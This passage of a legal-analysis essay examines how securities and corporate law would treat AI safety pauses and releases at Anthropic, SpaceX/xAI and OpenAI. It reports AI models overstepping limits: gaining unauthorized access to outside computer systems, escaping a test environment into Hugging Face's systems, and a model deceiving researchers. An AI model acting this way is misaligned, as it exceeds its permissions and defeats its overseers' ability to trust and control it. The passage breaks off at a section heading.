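The best-known example involved Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. Investors had bought $675 million of bonds to finance it. In the prospectus, the issuers said they believed the casino would earn enough to repay the bonds, but they also warned that it had no operating history and would be the largest in the city. In 1993, the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the investors' suit because these warnings were directly relevant to the forecast.

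Anthropic's warning that test results may delay, restrict or stop a release is much closer to what judges want, because it identifies the cause of the loss and the decision that would follow. A general warning that "our business involves risk" would not have been enough.

The same warning can mislead investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical when the harm has already happened. In 2018 Google's staff found that a fault in Google+, its social network, had exposed users' private data for years. An internal memo predicted trouble with regulators if the fault became public. Alphabet did not disclose it and told investors in its next quarterly report that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over that statement for this reason, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

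The court went further in a 2023 case against Facebook. The company had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data when it already knew the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the misuse had not yet hurt its business, but the judges said the warning could be misleading even if nobody yet knew how much harm would follow.

Other courts are more lenient. The federal appeals court in Cincinnati held in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015) that warnings are about the future and investors should not read them as reports on the present. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, but dismissed it in November 2024 without a ruling. The Ninth Circuit's stricter rule matters most for Anthropic, which has its headquarters in San Francisco.

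Anthropic seems to have written parts of its filing with this problem in mind. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had discovered to get administrator privileges, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

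If the company had written only that a model "could" break into an outside system, investors might have had a claim like the one against Facebook. Its statement about the models' goals is an assertion about the evidence, so it would be risky if staff had found contrary signs and left them out.

For the same reason, Anthropic could not safely keep repeating its standard warning about delays once management had decided to delay the next flagship model.

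### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it considered a new model, Claude Mythos, too dangerous for general release. It was the first model the company had publicly described this way, according to the Fortune article *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (2026).

Rule 10b-5 would not have required a listed company to announce that decision immediately unless its earlier statements had become misleading. Nasdaq's rules require companies to disclose material news promptly, but shareholders generally cannot sue to enforce them. Executives who knew about the decision would have had to avoid trading the company's stock until the announcement.

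Anthropic announced the restriction and gave safety as the reason, so investors would have had few grounds to allege that it lied. They might not have lost money either. The article put the company's value at around $380 billion, and a funding round in late May valued it at $965 billion. Rapid growth explains much of that rise, but the restriction evidently did not deter investors. News that a model is too powerful to sell can also be evidence that its developer is ahead of its rivals.

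Anthropic has since found a way to sell restricted models. In November it offered a later version, Mythos 5.2, to cybersecurity and biomedical research organizations that apply for access. Everyone else could buy Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with strong safeguards, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A restriction like this is easier to defend in a derivative suit than a complete halt because the company gives up less revenue.

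### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic has also restricted what customers may do with its models. It refused to give the Pentagon blanket permission to use them for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk.

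A federal district court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. Nolan reports that the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends.

Shareholders who objected to the refusal would be in much the same position as Kenneth Simeone, a Disney shareholder who wanted to investigate the company's quarrel with Florida's governor. Turning down a customer's terms is an ordinary business decision, and the customer's retaliation does not make it disloyal. A securities suit would be more promising if executives had assured investors that government sales were safe when officials had already threatened to end them.

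### The order of June 12

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration statement on June 1, as it announced at the time (Anthropic, 2026). On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

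If Anthropic had already been listed, its directors would have had a strong defense to a suit over the withdrawal because they were obeying an order. Investors would have looked instead at what executives had said in the weeks before. They could have claimed fraud if the company had been telling analysts that it expected no interruption after officials had privately threatened to block the models.

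The quick return of the models would have limited the damages. Take a share that falls from $100 to $80 on the day of the order, stays there for 19 days and then trades at $98 for the rest of the 90-day period. The average price is:

(19 × $80 + 71 × $98) ÷ 90 = about $94

An investor who bought a share at $100 because of a false statement, and still held it, could recover at most about $6 instead of $20. A short pause therefore exposes the company to much lower damages than a long one, even when someone has misled the market.

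Any company that lists after such an order has to describe it as something that has happened. Warning only that the government "could" take its models offline would repeat Facebook's mistake. Investors who had read about the order in the news would have a weaker claim, but under section 11 the company would have to prove that they knew about it.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe, according to the critical essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced that commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself on. *Longitudinal review*, an anonymous site also critical of Anthropic, says some decisions to delay now depend more on what competitors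 do, but does not present the change as proof of bad faith.

The essay puts Anthropic's value in 2023 at around $4 billion. By the time of the listing it was worth over $1 trillion, so keeping the original promise could have cost shareholders far more than in 2023.

A listed company can change a safety policy without shareholders' consent, but it must not keep describing the old one to investors as if it were still in force. The statement "we will pause if our safeguards are inadequate" would have been accurate in 2025 but probably misleading after February 2026.

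The change affects both kinds of suit. If Anthropic released a dangerous model under the old policy, investors could point to a specific promise that it had broken. Under the new one, they would have to argue that the company had not tried hard enough to reach a goal. But the old promise would also have helped Anthropic defend a pause, since shareholders would have bought knowing that the company had committed to stop. Now a pause looks more like a choice, so the directors would have to justify it more fully.

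Some specific commitments remain. If Anthropic tells investors that its board and trust must approve certain risk reports, and then releases a model without that approval, investors can compare the statement with the minutes of board and trust meetings.

The company also relaxed some restrictions shortly before its offering. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company said in September its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Better filters can stop fewer innocent requests and still catch the harmful ones, so these figures do not prove that the models became more dangerous. But if someone used a new model in an attack, shareholders would want to know whether the directors had seen evidence that the filters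 worked.

### Two readings of the filing

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He says it wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. As he reads the filing, Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless AI does more and more of the work of improving AI.

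Mills, by contrast, calls the filing unusually candid. Both can be right, because Mills compared Anthropic with other companies going public, while Mowshowitz looked for an account of how much it would give up for safety. If Mowshowitz is right, a long and expensive pause would surprise investors, and their lawyers would quote the passages about keeping up with rivals. They would still need evidence that executives were already planning the pause, or knew one was likely, when they published those passages.

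Other critics think the warnings leave Anthropic free to do whatever it likes. Experts told Ortutay that the company has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Sharma asks whether the power to stop a release would last if the company missed a revenue target.

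These critics are right about the law. A statement that Anthropic "may" withhold a model does not oblige it to withhold one. If it released a model after alarming tests, investors could not sue merely because it had said it might withhold one. They would need a false statement about the tests, an oversight claim or a breach of a legal duty.

The wording therefore makes a pause legally safer for Anthropic without making one more likely.

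### The first weeks of trading

On December 4 Anthropic's shares were still well above their offering price. News coverage up to early December reports no shareholder suit against the company over its offering and no new safety pause since the listing. The rise suggests that the warnings did not deter buyers, but it does not show how they would react to an actual delay.

In September, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down, or "pace the frontier", according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. If Mowshowitz has read the filing correctly, Anthropic is willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, and antitrust law makes that kind of pause the riskiest.

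If a court ruled that an agreement between competitors to pause was illegal, shareholders could also use that ruling. Neither the safe harbor nor an exculpation clause would protect Anthropic's directors if they knowingly kept to the illegal agreement. A pause Anthropic decided on alone would avoid this problem, because the antitrust claim depends on an agreement between competitors.

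## SpaceX and the limits a company can place on shareholder suits

SpaceX's investors gave up many of their rights to sue when they bought their shares, while Anthropic's shareholders kept most of the rights that Delaware and federal law give them. SpaceX went public in June 2026, four months after it acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot. Its governing documents prohibit class actions, waive jury trials and require anyone who sues on the company's behalf to own 3% of its shares. If courts enforce these terms, hardly any shareholder could sue over a safety pause or a reckless release.

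### What SpaceX's terms require

SpaceX was a Delaware corporation from 2002 until it became a Texas corporation in February 2024, according to its *Restated Certificate of Formation*. This charter gives Elon Musk's Class B shares ten votes each and the right to elect at least 51% of the board. Musk "shall serve as Chairman of the Board and Chief Executive Officer" if he is willing, and only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him. He held about 85% of all votes before the offering, and SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that he would control the outcome of shareholder votes.

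Investors who dislike Musk's decisions about AI safety therefore cannot replace him, so a lawsuit would be one of their few ways to put pressure on him. The bylaws restrict that too:

| Type of claim | Where a shareholder must bring it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative suit over a pause or a release | Texas Business Court | The plaintiff needs 3% of the shares |
| Section 11 claim over the registration statement | Texas Business Court | Each investor sues alone, without a jury |
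| Rule 10b-5 fraud claim | Arbitration in Houston | Each investor brings a separate case |

The Texas Business Court, a specialized state court that opened in 2024, cannot hear Rule 10b-5 claims because federal law reserves them for federal courts. The bylaws therefore send these claims to arbitration, a private proceeding decided by one or three arbitrators. If a court strikes down the arbitration clause, the claims go to federal court in Houston. The ban on class actions applies in all three venues, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026).

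Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* points out that the bylaws also protect the banks that sold the shares, which investors usually sue alongside the company in a section 11 case.

The exculpation clause in SpaceX's charter covers officers as well as directors, as far as Texas law permits. Unlike a Delaware clause, it could spare Musk from paying damages in a derivative suit if he halted a model as chief executive without asking the board.

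Under another clause, SpaceX gives up its claim to most business opportunities that its directors come across. Suppose SpaceX stopped work on a model for safety reasons and Musk then pursued a related opportunity through another of his companies. A shareholder might suspect that safety was a pretext, but usually could not argue that the opportunity had belonged to SpaceX.

### The Texas law behind the limits

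Texas enacted Senate Bill 29 in May 2025 to attract companies by giving directors and officers more legal certainty, as Winstead's *Texas Codifies Business Judgment Rule and Reforms Derivative Actions* (2025) explains. The law writes the business judgment rule into the state's business code and, at listed companies, applies it to officers as well as directors. A plaintiff must both rebut the rule's presumption and prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers.

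Delaware protects directors less than Texas does. In Delaware, directors with a conflict of interest may have to prove that their decision was entirely fair, whereas in Texas the shareholder would still have to prove something like fraud.

Oversight claims would also be harder. Boeing's shareholders argued that the directors had consciously ignored the 737 MAX's safety. A Texas judge might not consider that intentional misconduct, and shareholders would have to describe the misconduct in detail at the start of the case.

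Shareholders would also have fewer documents to work with than they had in Delaware. A listed Texas company can refuse a records demand connected with a lawsuit, according to the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Texas Mean Business* (2025). The 2025 law also excludes emails and text messages from these demands, according to Klemchuk's *8 Changes Companies Need to Know About Texas SB 25*. Under the text published by the Texas Legislature, shareholders can still seek documents through the court once a suit is under way. But they need evidence to write a complaint that will survive a motion to dismiss, and they may be unable to get it before filing.

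The minimum stake for derivative suits is optional. A listed company can set any figure up to 3% in its charter or bylaws, as can an unlisted company that has at least 500 shareholders and opts in. SpaceX chose 3%. Because boards can often amend bylaws themselves, a Texas AI developer could list without a minimum and add one later.

### Why the SEC stopped objecting to arbitration

For decades, a company that wanted to make its shareholders arbitrate securities claims risked being unable to go public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must declare a registration statement effective, and it could withhold its usual quick approval. According to Covington's *The SEC's Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* (2025), the SEC had worried that such clauses violated section 14 of the Securities Act, under which investors cannot waive their rights under the act.

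On September 17, 2025, the SEC removed this obstacle by a vote of 3–1, according to Weil's *The SEC's New Policy Statement Regarding Effectiveness Of Registration Statements* (2025). It decided that an arbitration clause "will not impact" whether it speeds up a registration. Its staff would instead check whether the company had disclosed the clause properly.

The SEC had discouraged clauses that require shareholders to arbitrate, but no court had ruled them illegal, and the SEC's new policy does not make them valid. Sen, Kerber and McGee therefore overstated the change when they reported in May 2026 that mandatory arbitration for shareholders "had long been illegal" until the SEC changed its mind. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Changes Staff's Role in Processing Registration Statements Containing Mandatory Arbitration Provisions* describes the change as the SEC giving up its role as gatekeeper, not as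 approval of the clauses. Gibson Dunn advised SpaceX on its offering, so it had a strong incentive to read the policy more favorably if it could.

### Why Anthropic could not simply copy SpaceX

A Delaware amendment took effect on August 1, 2025, a few weeks before the SEC acted. It lets a company choose where shareholders bring securities claims, but only if at least one Delaware court with jurisdiction remains open to them. That effectively rules out mandatory arbitration, according to Mondaq's *SEC Issues Policy Statement on Mandatory Arbitration Provisions*. Delaware already required companies to keep its courts open for disputes over directors' duties.

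A Delaware company might argue that the Federal Arbitration Act, which makes most arbitration agreements enforceable, overrides the state's rule. The SEC declined to take a position on whether it does. Delaware also has no general minimum stake for derivative suits. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore have to risk litigation over arbitration or reincorporate in another state to get the protections SpaceX has.

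### Who could afford 3% of SpaceX

SpaceX sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, for an implied valuation of about $1.77 trillion, according to Deminor's *How SpaceX's IPO Locks the Courthouse Door on Shareholders*. At that price:

- 3% × $1.77 trillion = about $53 billion
- $1.77 trillion ÷ $135 = about 13.1 billion shares, and 3% of them is about 393 million

A new investor would have had to buy 71% of all the shares in the offering to qualify. SpaceX was worth about $1.9 trillion in early December, according to El-Balad's *SPCX Stock* (2026), which raises the cost of qualifying to $57 billion. At Anthropic, by comparison, a shareholder with $2 million of stock can sue to enforce the balancing duty.

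Pooling would hardly help. A hundred pension funds with $500 million of SpaceX stock each would hold only $50 billion.

Musk easily owns enough stock to qualify, but he would be the most likely defendant. Among outside investors, Alphabet may have the best chance of qualifying. It led a $900 million funding round in 2015 and remains a significant shareholder, according to Stocktwits' *SpaceX IPO Takes Off*. But its subsidiary Google competes with xAI, so Alphabet would benefit if xAI held back a model and would have little reason to sue over the pause. If Alphabet sued over a dangerous release, SpaceX could accuse it of trying to weaken a competitor. Texas law requires a derivative plaintiff to represent the company's interests fairly, and a judge might doubt that a competitor would do so.

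Large fund managers such as Fidelity also own SpaceX shares, but they rarely bring derivative suits, and their holdings are often spread among many separate funds.

### What the ban on class actions does to a fraud claim

Suppose a SpaceX executive tells investors that a new model has passed its safety tests when it has failed them, and buyers pay $10 too much for each of 200 million shares. In a class action, their damages could reach $2 billion.

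Under the bylaws, each investor has to bring a separate case. If lawyers and economists cost $3 million per case, someone with 1,000 shares, who is owed $10,000, will not sue. Only an investor with more than 300,000 shares, worth $40.5 million at the offering price, could hope to come out ahead. If such investors hold half of the affected shares, SpaceX's exposure falls to $1 billion even if all of them sue.

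SpaceX normally pays the arbitrators' fees, which helps smaller investors a little. But when more than three shareholders bring claims over the same conduct, the first case goes ahead while the others wait, and the claimants have to share the fees with the company unless they win. This rule also makes it harder for lawyers to pressure SpaceX by filing thousands of cases at once. Attorneys quoted by Law360 thought the company might still face an impractical number of them.

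An arbitration award binds only the parties to it, so one investor's win doesn't establish anything for the next investor. This can also hurt the company, because SpaceX might have to defend the same statement repeatedly, whereas a class settlement ends nearly every claim at once. Covington, a law firm that advises companies, warns them that arbitration "may not always be preferable".

### Whether courts will enforce the terms

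News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no court challenge to SpaceX's terms or ruling on them. The 3% minimum has the firmest legal basis because a state statute expressly allows it. The legal basis for the ban on class actions is less certain and depends on the type of claim.

SpaceX can rely on the Federal Arbitration Act for claims that go to arbitration. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced a class-action waiver in an arbitration agreement even though an individual case would have cost more than the plaintiff could recover. Shareholders would argue that they never signed anything and that bylaws are not the kind of agreement Congress meant the Act to cover. SpaceX's bylaws, however, treat buying shares as consent.

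Section 11 claims go to the Texas Business Court, not to arbitration, so the Federal Arbitration Act does not protect the class-action ban for those claims. SpaceX would have to defend that part of the ban as an ordinary contract term, a defense Bloomberg Government considers more uncertain. Investors could also argue that the ban waives rights that section 14 protects.

A Delaware ruling on Tesla, which Musk also runs, is the closest precedent so far. In April 2024 Tesla announced a plan to move from Delaware to Texas and to require derivative suits to be filed in Texas courts. Shareholders hurried to file three such suits in Delaware, the last just hours before the vote that approved the move, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects Race to the Courthouse* (2026). Vice Chancellor David enforced the new bylaw and dismissed all three. The ruling suggests shareholders cannot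 escape a Texas forum clause by suing elsewhere first, but it did not concern arbitration or a ban on class actions.

A merger with Tesla could produce the first real test of SpaceX's limits on shareholder suits. In October, SpaceX's board formed a special committee to consider one, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. With billions of dollars at stake, investors who thought the price unfair would have a strong reason to challenge the terms.

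### Arguments for and against the limits

Supporters of these limits say small shareholders and their lawyers file weak suits to extract settlements, and other shareholders pay for them. A board that worries less about such suits can also make unpopular decisions more freely. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) calls it "incomplete" to treat the dispute purely as a question of shareholder protection, because Texas is offering companies a different kind of corporate law. Delaware judges can set aside an action that is legal but unfair, as The Texas Lawbook explains, whereas Texas gives boards more rules they can follow in advance.

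SpaceX also disclosed the terms and warned in its prospectus that they might make claims more expensive and limit the available remedies. Investors still bought $75 billion of stock. Those who valued the right to sue could have paid less or not bought the shares, although index funds may have to buy them regardless.

Critics respond that these limits deprive investors of compensation and remove a reason for executives to tell the truth. A coalition of advocacy groups accused SpaceX of trying to "decimate protections for shareholders", according to IR Impact's *Shareholder advocacy group challenges SpaceX governance ahead of blockbuster $1.75 trn IPO* (2026). The Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large investors, wrote to SpaceX on June 9 to object to its governance. Officials who oversee public pensions in New York and California had also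 protested, and Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who said SpaceX could now "get away with just about anything".

SpaceX's bylaws let a court review an arbitration award for legal errors much as it would review a trial judgment, so that critic was wrong in SpaceX's case to also say that arbitration eliminates appeals. But the bylaws require both sides to file their papers under seal as far as the law allows, so the public might never learn what the case was about.

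### What the limits do to safety

The limits apply equally to a hedge fund that objects to a pause and a pension fund that objects to a release, but they take more from the pension fund. Shareholders who challenge a cautious decision nearly always lose anyway, so the limits spare SpaceX's directors little more than the cost and distraction of such a suit. Suits over ignored dangers have a better record, as the Boeing settlement showed. The 3% minimum therefore weakens the pressure to be careful more than the pressure to keep selling.

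Musk's voting control further weakens the supporters' argument. At an ordinary company, directors might approve a dangerous release because they fear impatient investors will sue them or vote them out. Musk does not have to worry about being voted out, and Texas's business judgment rule would protect a pause made in good faith even without the 3% minimum.

The effect on fraud claims is more mixed. If the ban on class actions cuts the likely damages in half, a company that has already misled investors about a danger has less reason to keep hiding it. But lower damages also weaken the deterrent against misleading investors in the first place, and an executive makes that decision before deciding whether to admit the lie.

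Losing public information may do more harm than losing damages. Other companies, regulators and insurers could learn from the Boeing and Cruise suits how each company had handled its safety warnings. If SpaceX's investors discovered that xAI had hidden a bad test result, they might have to present the evidence in a private hearing in Houston.

The bylaws bind only shareholders and the company's own side, so the SEC can still sue over false statements, prosecutors can still bring charges, and people harmed by a model can still sue. In August SpaceX said it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*). Swift lists disputes over privacy, patents and sexualized fake images from Grok, but no shareholder suits.

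## OpenAI's shelved model and halted training

Between August and October 2026, OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models and shelved one it had planned to release. It had no public shareholders, so there was no share price that could fall and no class of investors who could sue. Its charter is also unusual in barring directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety or security.

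### Two pauses in training

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, early tests suggested that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety rules. On August 7 OpenAI announced that it would suspend any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, according to a Chinese wire report, 财联社's *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026).

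On August 18, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. It said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Altman said new models would still arrive soon but the slowdown would affect later releases, according to 刘 (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

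The largest run restarted on August 28, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors whether OpenAI keeps to its charitable mission.

OpenAI stopped again on September 20, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

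On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and planned to launch the successor in October. In internal tests, the new model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which drew on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

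Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Beaumont calls the decision a delay, while Gangwar calls it a cancellation. Both descriptions are partly true, since OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A listed company would have to choose between the two words carefully, because investors could call "delay" a half-truth if executives had already decided never to sell the model.

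The decision came at an awkward time. OpenAI's revenue rose 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. 刘 reports that some shareholders were disappointed because they wanted OpenAI to catch up with Anthropic. If OpenAI had been listed, it would have had many possible plaintiffs.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. In October 2025 it moved its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), which the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls. The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities in their states and could have challenged the change. OpenAI accepted conditions in return for their agreement not to object.

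The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the charter provision most important for a safety pause. It requires the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation to "consider only the Mission" when they decide questions of safety and security anywhere in OpenAI's business. They may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders." The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

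Other conditions affect who makes the decision:

- The foundation alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The PBC must also give the committee an approval right over its safety and security actions by contract.
- The committee's chair, currently the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and see its papers.
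- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change in the PBC's mission.

The clause's place in the charter matters because a charter can change, within limits, what directors owe their shareholders, and every investor buys shares subject to it. A promise to an attorney general binds the company but does not by itself change those duties.

### Whether the clause fits the balancing duty

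The balancing duty covers three interests, including shareholders' financial interests, but OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the public benefit on safety matters. No court has decided whether a charter can limit the duty this way.

The memorandum relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, under which the board manages the company except where the law or the charter provides otherwise. Before the restructuring, Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* argued that OpenAI had to write into its charter that the mission takes priority, because Delaware law otherwise lets the board of a public benefit corporation choose profit over purpose.

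A shareholder could answer that the special rules for PBCs override the general ones wherever they differ, and that section 365(a), which creates the balancing duty, makes no exception for charters. A charter can change the rule on bad faith in section 365(c), so the legislature evidently knew how to give companies a choice and did not do so for the balancing duty.

But section 365(a) concerns how the board manages the whole business. OpenAI's directors still weigh profit when they approve prices, budgets and most products, so they can plausibly claim to balance the three interests overall even if they exclude profit from safety decisions. This seems the better reading, partly because the statute has no formula for the balance, so a judge would have little basis for requiring directors to give shareholders' interests some weight in every decision. The Delaware attorney general's acceptance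 of the clause also helps OpenAI, although it does not bind a court.

### Whether it protects a board that pauses

If the clause is valid, directors who pause have a better defense than they would at an ordinary PBC. If a director wrote that the board ignored revenue in safety decisions, shareholders of an ordinary PBC could use the statement as evidence of a failure to balance, whereas at OpenAI it would show that the director had obeyed the charter.

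If a court struck the clause down, a board that had followed it would be in a weaker position because it would have no record of considering shareholders' interests. Directors without a conflict of interest would still probably owe no damages. Unless the charter says otherwise, Section 365(c) keeps their failure to balance interests from counting as bad faith, and it would be strange to find bad faith in directors who had followed their charter. The company could reduce the remaining risk by having its finance staff estimate the cost of a pause for the budget, separately from the safety decision.

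The clause also makes a reckless release harder to defend. Minutes showing that directors approved a dangerous model because the company was about to miss a revenue target would be evidence of a breach of the charter. A shareholder who sued over that breach could argue that the suit enforces the charter clause and not the balancing duty, so the 2% minimum stake does not apply. No court has considered that argument either.

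Directors could still defend a release by arguing that commercial success serves the mission, as Anthropic's founders argue about their own company.

The scope of the clause is uncertain too. As of September, OpenAI had not publicly explained what it counts as a safety or security issue, according to Not For Private Gain. Shelving a model because it deceived its testers clearly qualifies and postponing one because of a shortage of computers does not, but many real decisions would involve both kinds of reason. The clause also covers only the PBC's board and the foundation's safety committee, so a pause ordered by executives alone would need other defenses.

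### Who can enforce the promises

The public cannot enforce a PBC's duties, but at OpenAI a public official can partly do so. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a Delaware nonprofit, and OpenAI's are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In principle, the attorneys general could step in if the safety committee let a dangerous model out for commercial reasons, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). California can also take disputes over its memorandum to a San Francisco court.

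Investors have little power to push back through votes. They can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote of all shareholders, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The foundation owned 26% of the shares after the restructuring. If it opposed a removal, the other shareholders would have to be almost unanimous:

66.7% ÷ 74% = about 90% of the shares that the foundation does not own

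The foundation's independence is weaker than its legal powers. By September, Kolter was the only member of its board who did not also sit on the PBC's, though OpenAI had agreed to have a second by late October. The campaign found no public evidence that the foundation had its own staff to oversee the PBC. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. This would not normally disqualify a director, but a shareholder might argue that it does if the director's company badly needed the model under discussion.

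The foundation also has a right to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when caution might serve the public better.

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested model delays twice and met no resistance. It had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. His testimony came before the summer's security incidents, so it shows only that the committee could delay a release in calmer times.

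### The Astra decision if OpenAI had been listed

Suppose OpenAI had gone public in the spring of 2026 with its present charter. Its 10 billion shares trade at $125, giving it the $1.25 trillion valuation it has been seeking. On September 10, tests show that GPT-6.1 Astra deceives researchers and goes beyond its instructions. On September 28, the board, which is well informed and has no conflicts of interest, shelves the model. The shares fall to $115, and shareholders lose $100 billion.

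The test date, the share prices and the board's role are invented. The first two versions below differ only in what the company told investors. The third also changes the model's faults and the reason for shelving it.

#### No launch date

In the first version, executives never say when the model will be released. On September 28 the company announces that it has shelved the model and truthfully explains why. This version seems closest to what OpenAI did.

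A securities class action would probably fail at the first stage. The company had no general duty to announce a bad test result within 18 days, and the result did not contradict any promise it had made. Altman's remark in August that the slowdown would affect later releases would help the defense, because it gave investors notice that safety work could cause delays. A section 11 claim would also fail, since a test in September cannot make a registration statement from the spring false.

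Investors would have to look for another statement. If an executive had told a conference on September 20 that the next model was the company's "most reliable yet", their lawyers would base the case on that.

A derivative suit over the lost sales would face the business judgment rule, and the shareholder could not show that half the directors were unable to consider the complaint fairly. The PBC claim would fail too. A fund with $2 million of shares could bring it, but would have to persuade the judge that the charter clause was invalid and then overcome the PBC safe harbor.

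#### A promise of October

In the second version, the chief executive has already seen the failed tests when he tells investors on September 15 that the model will launch in October.

The promise is a forecast, so he would rely on the federal protection for forward-looking statements. Good warnings could protect the promise regardless of what he knew, but a warning that tests "could" delay a release is poor when the model has already failed those tests. If that was the company's only warning, the investors would need to show that he actually knew the date was false.

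A chief executive might have known about the failed tests and still honestly expected his engineers to solve the problem in a few weeks, in time for October. Developers often fix a problem and test again, and Jain's phrase that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" sounds like a near miss. The investors would need stronger evidence, such as a message from the safety team that October was no longer realistic. Researchers raised the concerns about the real model, and people in their position could become witnesses.

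The securities claim would probably survive with that kind of evidence, but a judge might well dismiss the case without it. If the chief executive had added that the tests were going well, the investors' case would be much easier to make, because that is a statement about the present.

Damages would be small beside the fall in market value. Suppose investors bought 300 million shares at $125 between September 15 and September 28 and still held them. Each paid $10 too much, for a total of $3 billion. Now suppose the shares stay at $115 for 45 days, then rise to $127 when a replacement model comes out, and stay there for another 45. The average over the 90 days is $121, so the statutory limit reduces the damages:

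- $125 − $121 = $4 a share
- 300 million × $4 = $1.2 billion, or 1.2% of the $100 billion loss

Shareholders could also bring a derivative suit to make the chief executive repay what his statement had cost the company. This suit would have a better legal basis than one over the shelving, because an officer who knowingly misleads investors breaches his duty of loyalty. But the board normally decides whether to sue him, so a judge would probably dismiss the suit unless at least half the directors had joined in the deception or depended on him.

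The PBC claim would fail for the same reasons as in the first version. The board's decision to shelve the model was still sound, and a false promise to investors has nothing to do with the board's duty to balance interests.

#### A false reason

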